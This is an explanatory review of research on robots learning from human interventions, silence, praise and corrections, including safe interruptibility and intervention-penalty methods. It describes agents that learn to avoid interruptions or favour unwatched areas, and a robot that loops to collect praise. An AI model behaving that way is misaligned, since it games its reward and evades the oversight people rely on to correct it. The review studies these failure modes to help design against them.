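*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bases a method on this kind of approval. It assumes that the expert finds some combinations of situation and action good enough. While the robot stays within these, the expert leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it strays, the expert takes over and brings it back.

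The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and always takes the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to meet a different condition for each part of a run:

| Part of the run | Condition |
|---|---|
| The robot acts and nobody intervenes | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| The last steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B |
| The takeover | Q(s, person's action) < Q(s, any other action) |

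B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to zero. Silence therefore only sets an upper limit on the cost of what the robot did. The robot can't infer from silence that its action was the best available, or which of two uncorrected actions was better.

As with Sirius, an engineer has to decide how many steps before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues used 15 for their robot, a small car. In the mug example, that would make steps 35 to 50 bad, and the robot's steps before 35 and after 80 good enough. Since the mistake began at step 40, five harmless steps would be counted as bad.

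The test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to take a sharp corner under a human driver's supervision. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less human driving than the new method, 223 recorded steps compared with 311. But it had learned mostly from jerky recoveries, and it kept weaving. Its final steering scored 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Learning from the driver's silence did not help the car avoid walls any faster, but it did show the car what ordinary driving looks like.

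The driver had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible, so the experiment nearly guaranteed the condition the method needs. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A very passive supervisor gave the car too little to learn from, and a very strict one had to do much more of the driving.

They then tried an inconsistent supervisor in a racing game. It was a neural network that often scored situations that looked alike very differently, so some bad situations counted as good. Learning was quick at first but soon levelled off. The researchers think a novice might have a similar effect, though they did not test one.

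A supervisor's silence may reveal little about the task, even when they intervene consistently. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, compare two extreme supervisors. One steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, so only the best behaviour avoids correction. The other steps in only to prevent one bad action in one situation, so many behaviours go uncorrected, including useless ones. For example, if someone steps in only to stop mugs from hitting the floor, their silence doesn't mean they approve of the shelf the robot puts the mugs on. The researchers measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in task performance between the best and worst behaviours that draw the fewest interventions. A smaller gap means a more informative supervisor.

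### Are people stricter with a capable robot?

A supervisor's standards may also depend on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three assumptions behind many methods that learn from corrections: that people correct a robot only when it is clearly departing from the task, that they can tell whether a correction is necessary, and that they balance precision against physical effort.

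Sixty people each supervised a Kinova arm while it tried 64 times to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. Half of them supervised a capable robot, which would have succeeded unaided in 75% of trials, and the rest supervised a poor one, which would have succeeded in 25%. In half of the planned failures, the robot was set to put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it was set to miss the holes.

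The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Its path could be predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so that an observer could quickly tell where it was going) or illegible (heading towards other holes first). Ten people supervised each combination. The robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its successes.

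The researchers expected people to trust the capable robot, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They also expected people to interrupt the poorly performing robot unnecessarily. The published results were the opposite on all three points.

| | Poor robot | Capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
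| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

With legible motion, people corrected the capable robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.8. They also let the capable robot deviate less before stepping in. The researchers measured deviation as the KL divergence between their estimate of the goals the robot's motion suggested and the correct goal. At the moment of correction, it was 0.0047 for the capable robot and 0.0075 for the poor one (p = 0.0015). Predictable motion gave similar results, but the study reports no such difference for illegible motion. Legibility did not significantly affect how well people judged whether a correction was necessary.

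Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a capable robot and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but wait longer with a poor one in case it succeeds. People could also be waiting to save effort, since someone who has to correct nearly every trial has less distance to push once the arm has carried the shape most of the way.

The gap in unnecessary corrections is about 0.6 standard deviations (F(1,54) = 6.05, p = 0.017), and the gap in missed ones is about 1.1 (F(1,54) = 17.41, p < 0.0001). These tests compare people, but the timing tests treat about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, so the timing results are less certain than they appear, as the researchers acknowledge.

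A more serious problem is that the missed-correction rates don't fit the number of corrections in the study. The poor robot was heading for failure in 1,440 of its 1,920 trials. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures and interrupted 2.0% of the successes, they would have made 1,287 corrections, but the published count is 1,411. Swapping the two robots' missed-correction rates gives 1,409. It also lowers the capable robot's expected count from 608 to 567, closer to the published 539.

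The researchers may therefore have assigned these rates to the wrong groups. If so, people missed more failures by the capable robot, as originally predicted. Only the raw data could settle this. The timing results don't depend on these rates, and the published rates of unnecessary corrections fit the counts reasonably well.

Whether the missed-correction rates are taken as published or swapped between the two robots, silence was better evidence of success for the capable robot, because it failed less often. With the published rates, about 1% of its uncorrected trials would have been failures, compared with 26% for the poor robot. With the rates swapped, the figures would be 4% and 8%. The study itself gives 7.1% for the capable robot and 4.1% for the poor one, and advises designers to be more wary of silence about a capable robot. But those two percentages also fit the other figures much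 better if they are swapped, so the advice is doubtful.

The evidence for a trade-off between precision and effort is weak. More forceful corrections tended to end closer to the right position, but the correlations in the six conditions were only 0.01 to 0.18.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

A person who takes over at step 50 has put up with the first 49 steps, but may have been unhappy with the last few. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this as error that builds up until it passes the person's threshold, so people with higher thresholds step in later. The stalling that Teegavarapu and colleagues saw before takeovers fits this model. Silence is therefore least reliable as a sign of approval just before the person takes over.

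The timing can also help to show what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used recordings of 120 people supervising the same kind of shape-sorting task. They trained a neural network to predict when someone with a given goal would correct a given path, and then applied Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moment of correction, path) ∝ P(moment of correction | goal, path)

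For each possible goal, the robot in effect estimates how likely a person with that goal would have been to let it come this far and then stop it here. If the arm has moved steadily away from the blue hole for several seconds, someone who wanted it to reach that hole would probably have stepped in earlier, so the silence before the correction is evidence that blue is not the goal.

The researchers combined this timing evidence with spatial evidence: where the person grasped the arm and which direction they first moved it. For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combination identified the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. It did worse than spatial evidence alone when they included the latest corrections, in which people often grasped the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing when the robot had data on where the person let go, since that was usually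 at the goal.

Only 6.5% of corrections came before 70% of the path was complete, so the robot would usually get its clue late. This limits how much timing can help in practice. All the tests used existing recordings, and no robot has yet used the method while someone was correcting it.

The results also cast doubt on the usual model of why people step in. A network that used seven features of the motion predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of the path. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections. People may pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as expected than to how far it still has to go.

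### Mistakes that people leave alone

People sometimes stay silent about mistakes they have clearly seen. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), 40 students taught a mobile robot the names of household objects over five sessions each. After teaching it five objects in a session, they asked it to point to objects on the table, and they could reteach any it got wrong.

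Half the participants taught a robot whose learning method forgot objects from earlier sessions. Its average accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to between 22% and 29% in the later ones. The other half taught a robot that remembered earlier objects, and its accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. Both robots therefore made many mistakes, but participants retaught misidentified objects from the current session in only 46 of the 200 sessions, and 22 of the 40 participants never did so. Only six participants retaught an object from an earlier session.

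Participants did not reteach objects significantly more often when the robot was forgetful. Ayub and colleagues still find the reteaching encouraging, since nobody had offered a reward for it. But participants left most of the robot's wrong answers uncorrected, so a robot that treated silence as approval would have learned those answers as correct.

The setting may have discouraged people from correcting the robot. The demonstration before the first session showed only one round of teaching, and reteaching an object meant going back to a tablet and recording it again. Silence about a harmless mistake may mean only that correcting it is too much trouble. Someone who sees a cup about to fall has a much stronger reason to act.

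### Praise and scolding

People also correct robots by telling them they have done well or badly. This feedback seems clearer than silence, but how people give it depends on what went wrong.

In an online study for *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed 62 people six short videos of a robot arm preparing a salad. In four of them, the robot made a mistake, such as spilling onions or adding dishwasher pods. One group of 32 could rate the robot's behaviour as good or bad, or tell it which movement to make. They tended to rate the successes and give instructions after the mistakes. A robot that learned only from the ratings would have missed many of their corrections.

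The mistake with the dishwasher pods was an exception. Participants considered it the worst mistake, but they responded to it with ratings more often than they did to the others. One participant explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept" than a matter of movement, so it was hard to correct with instructions. A rating of "bad" could therefore mean that the available instructions did not fit the error.

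The other 30 participants wrote feedback in their own words. Some encouraged the robot after it failed, including one who told it, in effect, that it would succeed next time. Others criticized successful runs, in one case because the robot hadn't added the tomatoes first. A robot that took kind words as a sign of success and criticism as a sign of failure would have learned the wrong thing in both cases. Everyone had to comment on every video, so the study can't show which mistakes people would have said nothing about.

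Reinforcement learning usually treats praise as a reward for what the robot has just done. In 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported that untrained people teaching a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it would do next. These teachers also gave more positive than negative feedback, possibly to motivate the robot. If someone praises a robot as it turns towards the right cup, they may mean "go on", but the robot will treat the praise as a reward for the turn it has already made.

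A bigger problem arises if the robot tries to collect as much praise as possible. Suppose a person gives it 1 point for carrying a mug to a shelf and 1 point for putting it down, which ends the task, but takes away half a point if it carries the mug off again. At the shelf, the robot can put the mug down for 1 point, or it can repeatedly carry the mug away and back for a net gain of half a point each time. If each movement takes one step and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, going back and forth forever is worth about 25 points, so the robot will never put the mug down.

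Each judgement in this example is reasonable, since carrying the mug to the shelf was good and carrying it away was bad. The robot gains from repeating the loop only because the scolding subtracts less than the praise adds. If the person took away a full point, each round trip would gain nothing and the robot would finish. But people would have to balance praise and scolding this way for every possible loop, and those who tend to be encouraging are likely to leave some loops with a net gain. The takeover bonus in the previous section created a similar trap, because it gave the robot a reason to repeat a mistake to get the help that followed.

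The alternative is to treat praise as communication. In 2019, Mark Ho and colleagues reported experiments in which people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments to signal what the learner should do, rather than as amounts for it to accumulate. "Good" then means that an action was right in its situation. The robot learns to carry the mug to the shelf when it is away from the shelf, to put it down when it arrives, and not to carry it off again. Repeating a praised step brings no benefit, so the robot stops looping. But it still has to work out which action the person meant, and whether they were judging that action or encouraging the robot.

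### What a robot can safely infer from silence

A robot can take a person's silence as evidence that its behaviour was tolerable if the person was watching, could recognise a mistake and could easily have stopped it. The ceiling on cost in expert intervention learning suits this kind of evidence better than copying the uncorrected actions as demonstrations. Silence should count for less if the robot often fails or if the moment came just before a takeover. It should also count for less if the person is new to the robot, because participants in the study of capable and poor robots missed more corrections in the first half of their sessions.

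Mistaking silence for approval is usually worse than learning from an unnecessary correction. Wang and colleagues point out that an unnecessary correction still reflects what the task requires, but that a robot can learn to treat a failure as a success if a needed correction is missed. A robot that can't tell whether anyone was watching should therefore learn nothing from silence.

Silence is especially poor evidence that an earlier correction taught the right lesson. Suppose an accidental push has taught a robot that a cup's angle doesn't matter, and the next ten cups it carries are empty. It tilts them all, and nobody objects because nothing spills. If the robot counts those ten runs as approval of tilting in general, it will be more confident in the wrong lesson when someone hands it a full cup.

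## Can a robot learn to avoid being corrected?

A robot that counts silence as approval tends to repeat whatever nobody interrupts. It may learn to do its job better, or it may only learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it. An interruption here is any correction, including a takeover, that stops the robot or temporarily replaces its actions. Researchers have built some learning rules that keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns, and others that turn each interruption into a penalty.

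### The robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying matters more, so the designers want the robot outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, even ignoring the time it takes, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, which nobody intended.

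Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right rewards, so the interruptions can only distort what the robot learns. They call a robot safely interruptible if this distortion fades with time. No matter how people interrupt it, the robot must end up making the choices that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

The definition also rules out learning to seek interruptions, which a robot with a single critic would learn to do from the takeover bonus. When Teegavarapu and colleagues tried this setup on a 20-by-20 grid, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck on its way to the goal.

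### Two routes

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference between learning rules. A robot can deliver a parcel by route A, which is worth 10, or route B, which is worth 6. On half of its trips along A, a person stops it halfway and it earns 0. Nobody stops it on B. A robot that averages what it earned on each route values A at 5, so it chooses B.

Sarsa and Q-learning are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table with a value Q for each action in each situation, and after every step they move the value of the latest action towards a target:

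Sarsa's target = reward + γ × Q(next situation, the action that actually came next)

Q-learning's target = reward + γ × the highest Q in the next situation

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but it can be 1 here. Halfway along A, the robot can continue, worth 10, or stop, worth 0. When a person stops it, Sarsa uses the 0, so the value of setting out on A settles at 5. Q-learning always uses the 10, because continuing was the best action available, so it keeps the value at 10.

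Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed. As the robot's random exploration decreases to zero, Safe Sarsa's value for A also approaches 10.

As long as the person keeps stopping the Q-learning robot, it earns an average of 5 per trip on A when it could earn 6 on B.

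The result also depends on how the software records the interruption. If the person lifts the robot off the floor while the log still shows "continue", continuing earns 10 on some trips and 0 on others, and Q-learning values A at 5 too. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by treating an interruption as a temporary change of the robot's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. This approach suits a shove on the arm less well than a takeover through the controls, where the software can log the person's action.

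Deleting the interrupted trips is not a safe alternative. Armstrong told the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, that deleting certain histories from the training data changes an agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways". Suppose A is worth 10 when the aisle is clear and 0 when boxes block it, the aisle is blocked half the time, and the person stops the robot only then. Without interruptions A would average 5, so B is better. A robot that deletes the interrupted trips learns only from trips with a clear aisle, so it values A at 10.

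### What the proof requires

To value continuing correctly, the robot has to continue sometimes. The formal definition therefore limits how often an interruption takes effect:

actual policy = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × robot's own policy

I is the chance that the current situation triggers an interruption, and θ is a cap that starts below 1 and rises towards it. Orseau and Armstrong specify that these numbers apply after someone has pressed the stop button, so the proof assumes a button that occasionally does nothing. Under one of their schedules, θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c at 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the robot fewer chances to learn what it would have done. Few people would accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails, but without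 these failures the guarantee does not cover a situation in which the person always intervenes.

The proof for Q-learning also requires a finite set of situations, all reachable from one another, and a robot that tries every action in each situation infinitely often. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it needs a neural network in place of the table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

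### Making each interruption a penalty

A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped. That wastes information if the person stopped it because of a mistake that its reward does not capture, or if the robot has no reward at all.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use human interruptions as the reward signal. Their robot gets −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and reinforcement learning trains it to avoid the penalties. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right that something has gone wrong, even though braking that way is a poor example of how to drive.

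The method therefore needs the person to intervene at the right times, but doesn't need their actions to be good. In the simulations, an artificial expert intervened with 95% probability when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and with 5% probability otherwise. A separate value function compared the actions, so an expert that performed badly could still judge well when to intervene. The table shows the results with the weakest expert on each task. Scores for the pen are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other two tasks matches a reference expert.

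| Task (expert's own score) | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen (about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking on two legs (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

On the walking task, HG-DAgger copied the weak expert's actions and ended up about as weak, while training with the penalties produced nearly perfect walking. Not all of the success came from the penalties, since hopping with random interventions scored 75.1. Training began with recordings of good performance, and imitation without any interventions already scored 64.8 on hopping.

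Luo and colleagues also tested the expert's judgement separately from its walking skill. They kept the weak walking expert but replaced the value function that decided when to intervene. The robot scored 102.9 with a very good value function, 66.8 with a mediocre one and 33.6 with a poor one.

They also tested the method on a real Franka arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate.

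### When the penalty teaches the wrong thing

In the two-route example, RLIF values route A at −0.5, because half the trips on it end in a penalty, and route B at 0.

| Learning rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 5 | 6 | B |
| Q-learning or Safe Sarsa | 10 | 6 | A |
| RLIF | −0.5 | 0 | B |

Changing the update rule would not help, because the penalty is now part of the reward that the robot tries to maximise. If the person stopped the robot because it was scraping the shelves on A, the robot should choose B or, better still, find a way to drive along A without scraping them. If they stopped it because of rain, the robot has learned something false, and would have learned it even if A had been worth 1,000.

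Occasional needless interruptions do little harm if they are equally likely everywhere, because the robot can't avoid them by changing route. The rain is a problem because it affects only one route. Uneven supervision has a similar effect. Suppose a supervisor can see one aisle but not the next, and the robot drives equally badly in both. All the penalties come from the first aisle, and RLIF gives an unwatched step the same reward of 0 as a good one, so the robot learns to favour the second. Designers could reduce both problems by leaving unwatched steps out of the reward data and by letting people mark an interruption as unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

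Even well-founded interruptions may not teach a robot enough about its task. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who stepped in only when it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander learned to avoid the ground, so it was no longer interrupted, but it never landed. According to their analysis, once RLIF has found the behaviours that nobody interrupts, it has no reward to help it choose among them, so it favours the most random.

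Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also penalises the robot for departing from the policy it started with:

score = −(interventions) − ω × KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

KL is the KL divergence between the two policies, and ω is its weight. The original policy had learned something about landing from demonstrations, and with RIFT the lander landed successfully. RIFT also performed better than RLIF when the interventions came late. But it can only preserve knowledge that the original policy has. When the original policy had been trained only on interventions and landed in almost half of its attempts, RIFT barely changed the success rate.

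RIFT doesn't solve the rain problem either. If the original policy chose A 90% of the time, an ω of 1 would reduce that to about 85%, and an ω of 0.1 would reduce it to about 6%. A large ω protects the robot from misleading interruptions but weakens the effect of justified ones just as much.

A drop in interruptions is therefore poor evidence of progress unless someone also measures how well the robot does its job. This matters because some developers explicitly aim to reduce interruptions. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) presents a method for training robots without any reward, with the goal of finding a policy that minimises human intervention and best captures human preferences.

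### Tests with real people

Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated supervisors. In the four-person test by Teegavarapu and colleagues, RLIF failed to learn either task within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The researchers were testing a rival method and the training was short, so the failure doesn't contradict the success with the peg. But RLIF may have failed because people tend to step in only after the robot has stalled. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times, so the last step before a takeover was often not the one at fault.

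In the mug example, RLIF would penalise step 49, just before the takeover, although the mistake began at step 40. Reinforcement learning also lowers the value of the steps that led there, including harmless ones. If every run went this way and the discount factor γ were 0.99, step 40 would have a value of −0.91 and the harmless step 30 a value of −0.83. The robot can learn that step 30 is harmless only from runs that pass through the same situation and don't end in a takeover.

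Other robot systems take their reward from the task alone. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot gets 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, so a takeover carries no extra penalty. The task critic of Teegavarapu and colleagues also has the main feature of Safe Sarsa, because its target uses an action from the robot's policy rather than the person's. This should limit the bias, but nobody has proved that it does in a neural network, where changing the value of one situation also changes the values of similar ones.

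Choosing actions cautiously can bring the bias back. *GAINS* (2026) handles inconsistent interventions by learning the range of outcomes each action may have and choosing actions by the worse end of that range. Its method trained faster than earlier ones in simulation and on two real robot systems, with less unsafe exploration. But if the interrupted trips counted among the outcomes of route A, a robot that judged A by its worst outcomes would take route B.

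### Several robots, and what is still theory

A robot can also learn from another robot's interruptions, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If a person keeps stopping one robot on route A, a second robot finds the way blocked and may learn to avoid A, even though nobody ever stopped it. Giving each robot its own safely interruptible rule doesn't prevent this, because the first robot is part of the second robot's surroundings. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different definition of safe interruptibility for groups, which does not rely on the robots' final policies being optimal.

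*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) discusses the idea in applied work on drones. It cites an analysis in which some learning agents ignored changes to their actions, while others adapted to avoid changes that reduced their reward. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the case of the rain, in which people interrupt a robot for reasons unrelated to its performance. They measured success and human effort, so it is still unknown how strongly such interruptions would bias a real robot.

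Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible. They name policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of working from a table of values, as a doubtful case. They also describe a case where ignoring interruptions would be wrong. If someone switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, it should finish or secure what it is doing beforehand. A robot that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to put the mug down first.

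## Can further corrections undo a wrong lesson?

The obvious remedy for a wrong lesson, whatever its cause, is to correct the robot again. For a robot that adjusts a few weights, simple arithmetic shows how well this should work. That arithmetic does not apply to neural networks, which spread each lesson over many parameters.

### Subtracting the mistake

Since the all-at-once rule only adds terms to the starting weights, a robot that keeps a list of those terms can remove any of them exactly. In the worked example, subtracting the accidental −0.15 brings the cup weight back from 0.85 to 1.0 and leaves the table weight at 0.30. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so the robot can remove the term just as exactly ten pushes later.

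Deleting the accidental change can still go wrong if some of those ten pushes were attempts at repair. If the person has already pushed the cup weight back up to 0.95, deleting the original −0.15 raises it to 1.10, and the robot then gives too much priority to keeping the cup upright. To avoid this, the person deleting the accidental change has to delete the repairs as well.

Exact subtraction also fails if the robot clips its weights, which means keeping them within fixed limits. Suppose the lower limit is 0 and an accidental push would reduce a weight of 0.10 by 0.15. The weight stops at 0, so adding 0.15 back gives 0.15 instead of the original 0.10. The robot could record the actual change, 0.10, but that fails if a deliberate push should then reduce the weight by another 0.05. The weight is already at 0, so the deliberate push has no effect, and undoing the accident returns the weight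 to 0.10 when it should be 0.05.

Rescaling causes a similar problem. If the robot rescales its weights to add up to 1 after every update, each push changes all of them, so an old term no longer has its stored size. In both cases, the reliable method is to keep the original feature differences and recalculate the weights from the beginning without the mistake.

A person who can correct the robot only by moving its arm can add another term, but can't see or delete the existing ones.

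### Pushing back by hand

Suppose the weights are 0.30 for the table and 0.85 for the cup, and the person straightens the cup. Their push raises the cup feature by 0.3, but it also lifts the arm a little, which lowers the table feature by 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the cup weight returns to 1.0 and the table weight falls to 0.25. The correction has undone the accidental change to the cup weight, but also a sixth of what the person deliberately taught the robot about the table.

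The person can press the arm down again, but if they are as clumsy as the first time, they will tip the cup half as much as they lower it.

| | Table weight | Cup weight |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| After the first push | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| After straightening the cup | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| After pressing down again | 0.30 | 0.975 |
| After straightening it again | 0.292 | 1.0 |

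Lowering the cup has a side effect half as large as the intended change, and straightening it has a side effect a third as large, so each pair of pushes leaves ½ × ⅓ = ⅙ of the previous error. If both side effects were as large as the intended changes, the product would be 1, and repeating the pushes would not reduce the error. If the product were above 1, each pair of pushes would increase the error.

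In line with the 2018 survey, one-at-a-time learning avoids the problem in this example, because the straightening push updates only the cup weight.

People also have to notice that an error remains. They see the robot's movement but not its weights, and a cup weight of 0.975 may produce the same path as 1.0. If it does, they will stop correcting, and the remaining error may matter only in a later task where the choice between keeping the cup level and keeping it low is closer.

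### Changing a robot's mind

Some robots keep a probability for each of several possible objectives. Suppose a robot starts with two equally likely objectives, and a person makes three misleading corrections, each 20 times as likely under the wrong objective as under the right one. The odds in favour of the wrong objective are then 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. Three equally strong corrections in the other direction bring the odds back to even, and a fourth makes the robot favour the right objective. If the later corrections are more ambiguous, each only twice as likely under the right objective as under the wrong one, the robot needs thirteen of them before it favours the right objective.

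A robot that rounds very small probabilities down to zero can't recover, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An engineer can prevent this by never letting a hypothesis's probability fall below, say, 1%. The odds against it then can't exceed 99 to 1, and two strong corrections are enough to reverse them.

The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley use makes early mistakes especially hard to undo. In the simplified case from earlier, with P and N both starting at 1 and M at zero, the gain is 0.5 for the first correction, 0.33 for the second and 0.09 for the tenth. If the first correction is an accident and the next eight are perfect, a fifth of the original error remains. Setting M above zero, to allow for people changing their minds, keeps the gain from shrinking towards zero.

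*Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a wrong correction followed by a right one would probably make this robot less certain, and so prompt it to seek more corrections. That would be useful, but a standard Kalman filter's uncertainty depends on how many corrections it has received and how noisy the engineer expects them to be, regardless of whether the corrections agree.

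### Reading corrections together

A robot can misinterpret a repair if it considers each push separately. Li and Canberk give the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will conclude that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

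Their method instead gives the whole series of pushes a score under each possible objective θ:

score(θ) = Σ ρ^(K − t) R(path after push t) − λ Σ ‖push t‖²

K is the number of pushes, R is the value of a path under θ, and λ sets the cost of effort. The number ρ makes earlier pushes count for less. The robot then compares this score with the best that anyone could have achieved with K pushes under the same objective:

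P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(score(θ) − best score(θ))

If someone cared only about where the bag ended up, restoring its shape would be wasted effort, so the pushes would fall well short of the best score. Squeezing the bag slightly and then restoring it is about the best one person can do if they care about both its position and its shape.

Finding the best score requires searching over when and how hard to push. This search takes too long to run during contact, so the robot runs it beforehand for a list of candidate objectives and stores the results.

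Discounting earlier corrections also makes mistakes easier to reverse. If each correction in the example with odds of 8,000 to 1 counted half as much as the next, a single strong correction in the other direction would be just enough to outweigh them. But correct lessons would fade at the same rate.

In a test with two real Franka arms, nine people each gave corrections in five episodes. Li and Canberk told them which objective to teach, then compared three ways of interpreting the corrections. Interpreting all the corrections together identified the right objective in 37 of the 45 episodes (82.22%). Using only the final path identified it in 53.33%, and treating each correction separately in 31.11%. With three candidate objectives, guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

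When the robot interpreted each correction separately, it sometimes gave the right objective a high probability at first, but further corrections helped make another objective more probable.

An online study helps explain when interpreting corrections together is worthwhile. Fifteen participants used arrow keys to correct simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding a danger zone. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections. With two robots that also had to keep formation, the final path was much less informative than the series, because participants, correcting one robot at a time, could not fix everything.

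The method assumes that each push is deliberate, and the squeezed bag was an unavoidable side effect that participants knew about. The method should also help when someone accidentally tilts a cup, since they would have no reason to straighten it if they didn't mind the tilt, but Li and Canberk did not test such slips. The robot's list of possible objectives also always included the right one.

### Making the learning rule more forgiving

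People sometimes push too hard when fixing a mistake. The robot overshoots, they push it back, and it may keep swinging between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines stable. The robot's weights change with each update, and a stable learning rule should keep bringing them closer to the person's true weights.

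Let e be the true weights minus the current ones, and c the change that a push causes. The error gets smaller when

‖c‖² < 2 (e · c)

The change must therefore point roughly in the right direction and not be too large. With a single weight, it must be less than twice the error. If the cup weight is 0.85 and should be 1.0, a change of +0.25 overshoots but still brings the weight closer to its target. A change of +0.40 takes the weight to 1.25, further from the target than before.

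The push that straightened the cup in the earlier example meets the condition despite its side effect. It changed the weights by −0.05 and +0.15, so the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.045. The distance to the correct weights fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

Mehta and colleagues call the set of inputs that meet the condition a basin of attraction. StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) enlarges this basin by training a small neural network to adjust each update. The network trains before the robot meets anyone, on simulated people whose preferences come from a distribution the designer considers likely. These people push correctly apart from random noise, and the network learns adjustments that shrink the error for as many pushes as possible. An adjustment can't be larger than the original update, so it can at most cancel or double that update.

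The results tables in *StROL RAL*, VT-Collab's code repository for the project, give the average regret for 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm. "Discounting" below refers to Bobu and colleagues' method, in which the robot learns less from pushes it can't explain.

| Simulated person | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Discounting | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
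| More noise, plus a consistent bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences from a different distribution | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The differences in the last row are not significant. In a driving simulation, StROL also lost its advantage when the simulated people were much noisier and more biased than in training. The method therefore depends on how well the designer can predict what people want and how they push, though a rough idea of one can make up for not knowing the other.

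One simulation closely resembles undoing a wrong lesson. The simulated person gave corrections for one task during the first two timesteps and for a different task during the next three. StROL adapted to the change better than the other rules, but both tasks were among those it had trained for.

Twelve people from Virginia Tech then taught a real Franka arm to carry a cup past a pitcher. They did three tasks with each of three learning rules.

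| | One-at-a-time | Discounting | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Time spent correcting (seconds) | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.38 |

StROL did significantly better on both measures, and participants found it more intuitive. With the other two rules, some people corrected the robot for a long time and its regret stayed high, while others gave up after a few corrections. Average correction time can hide this, because someone who gives up early can have the same short time as someone who succeeds quickly.

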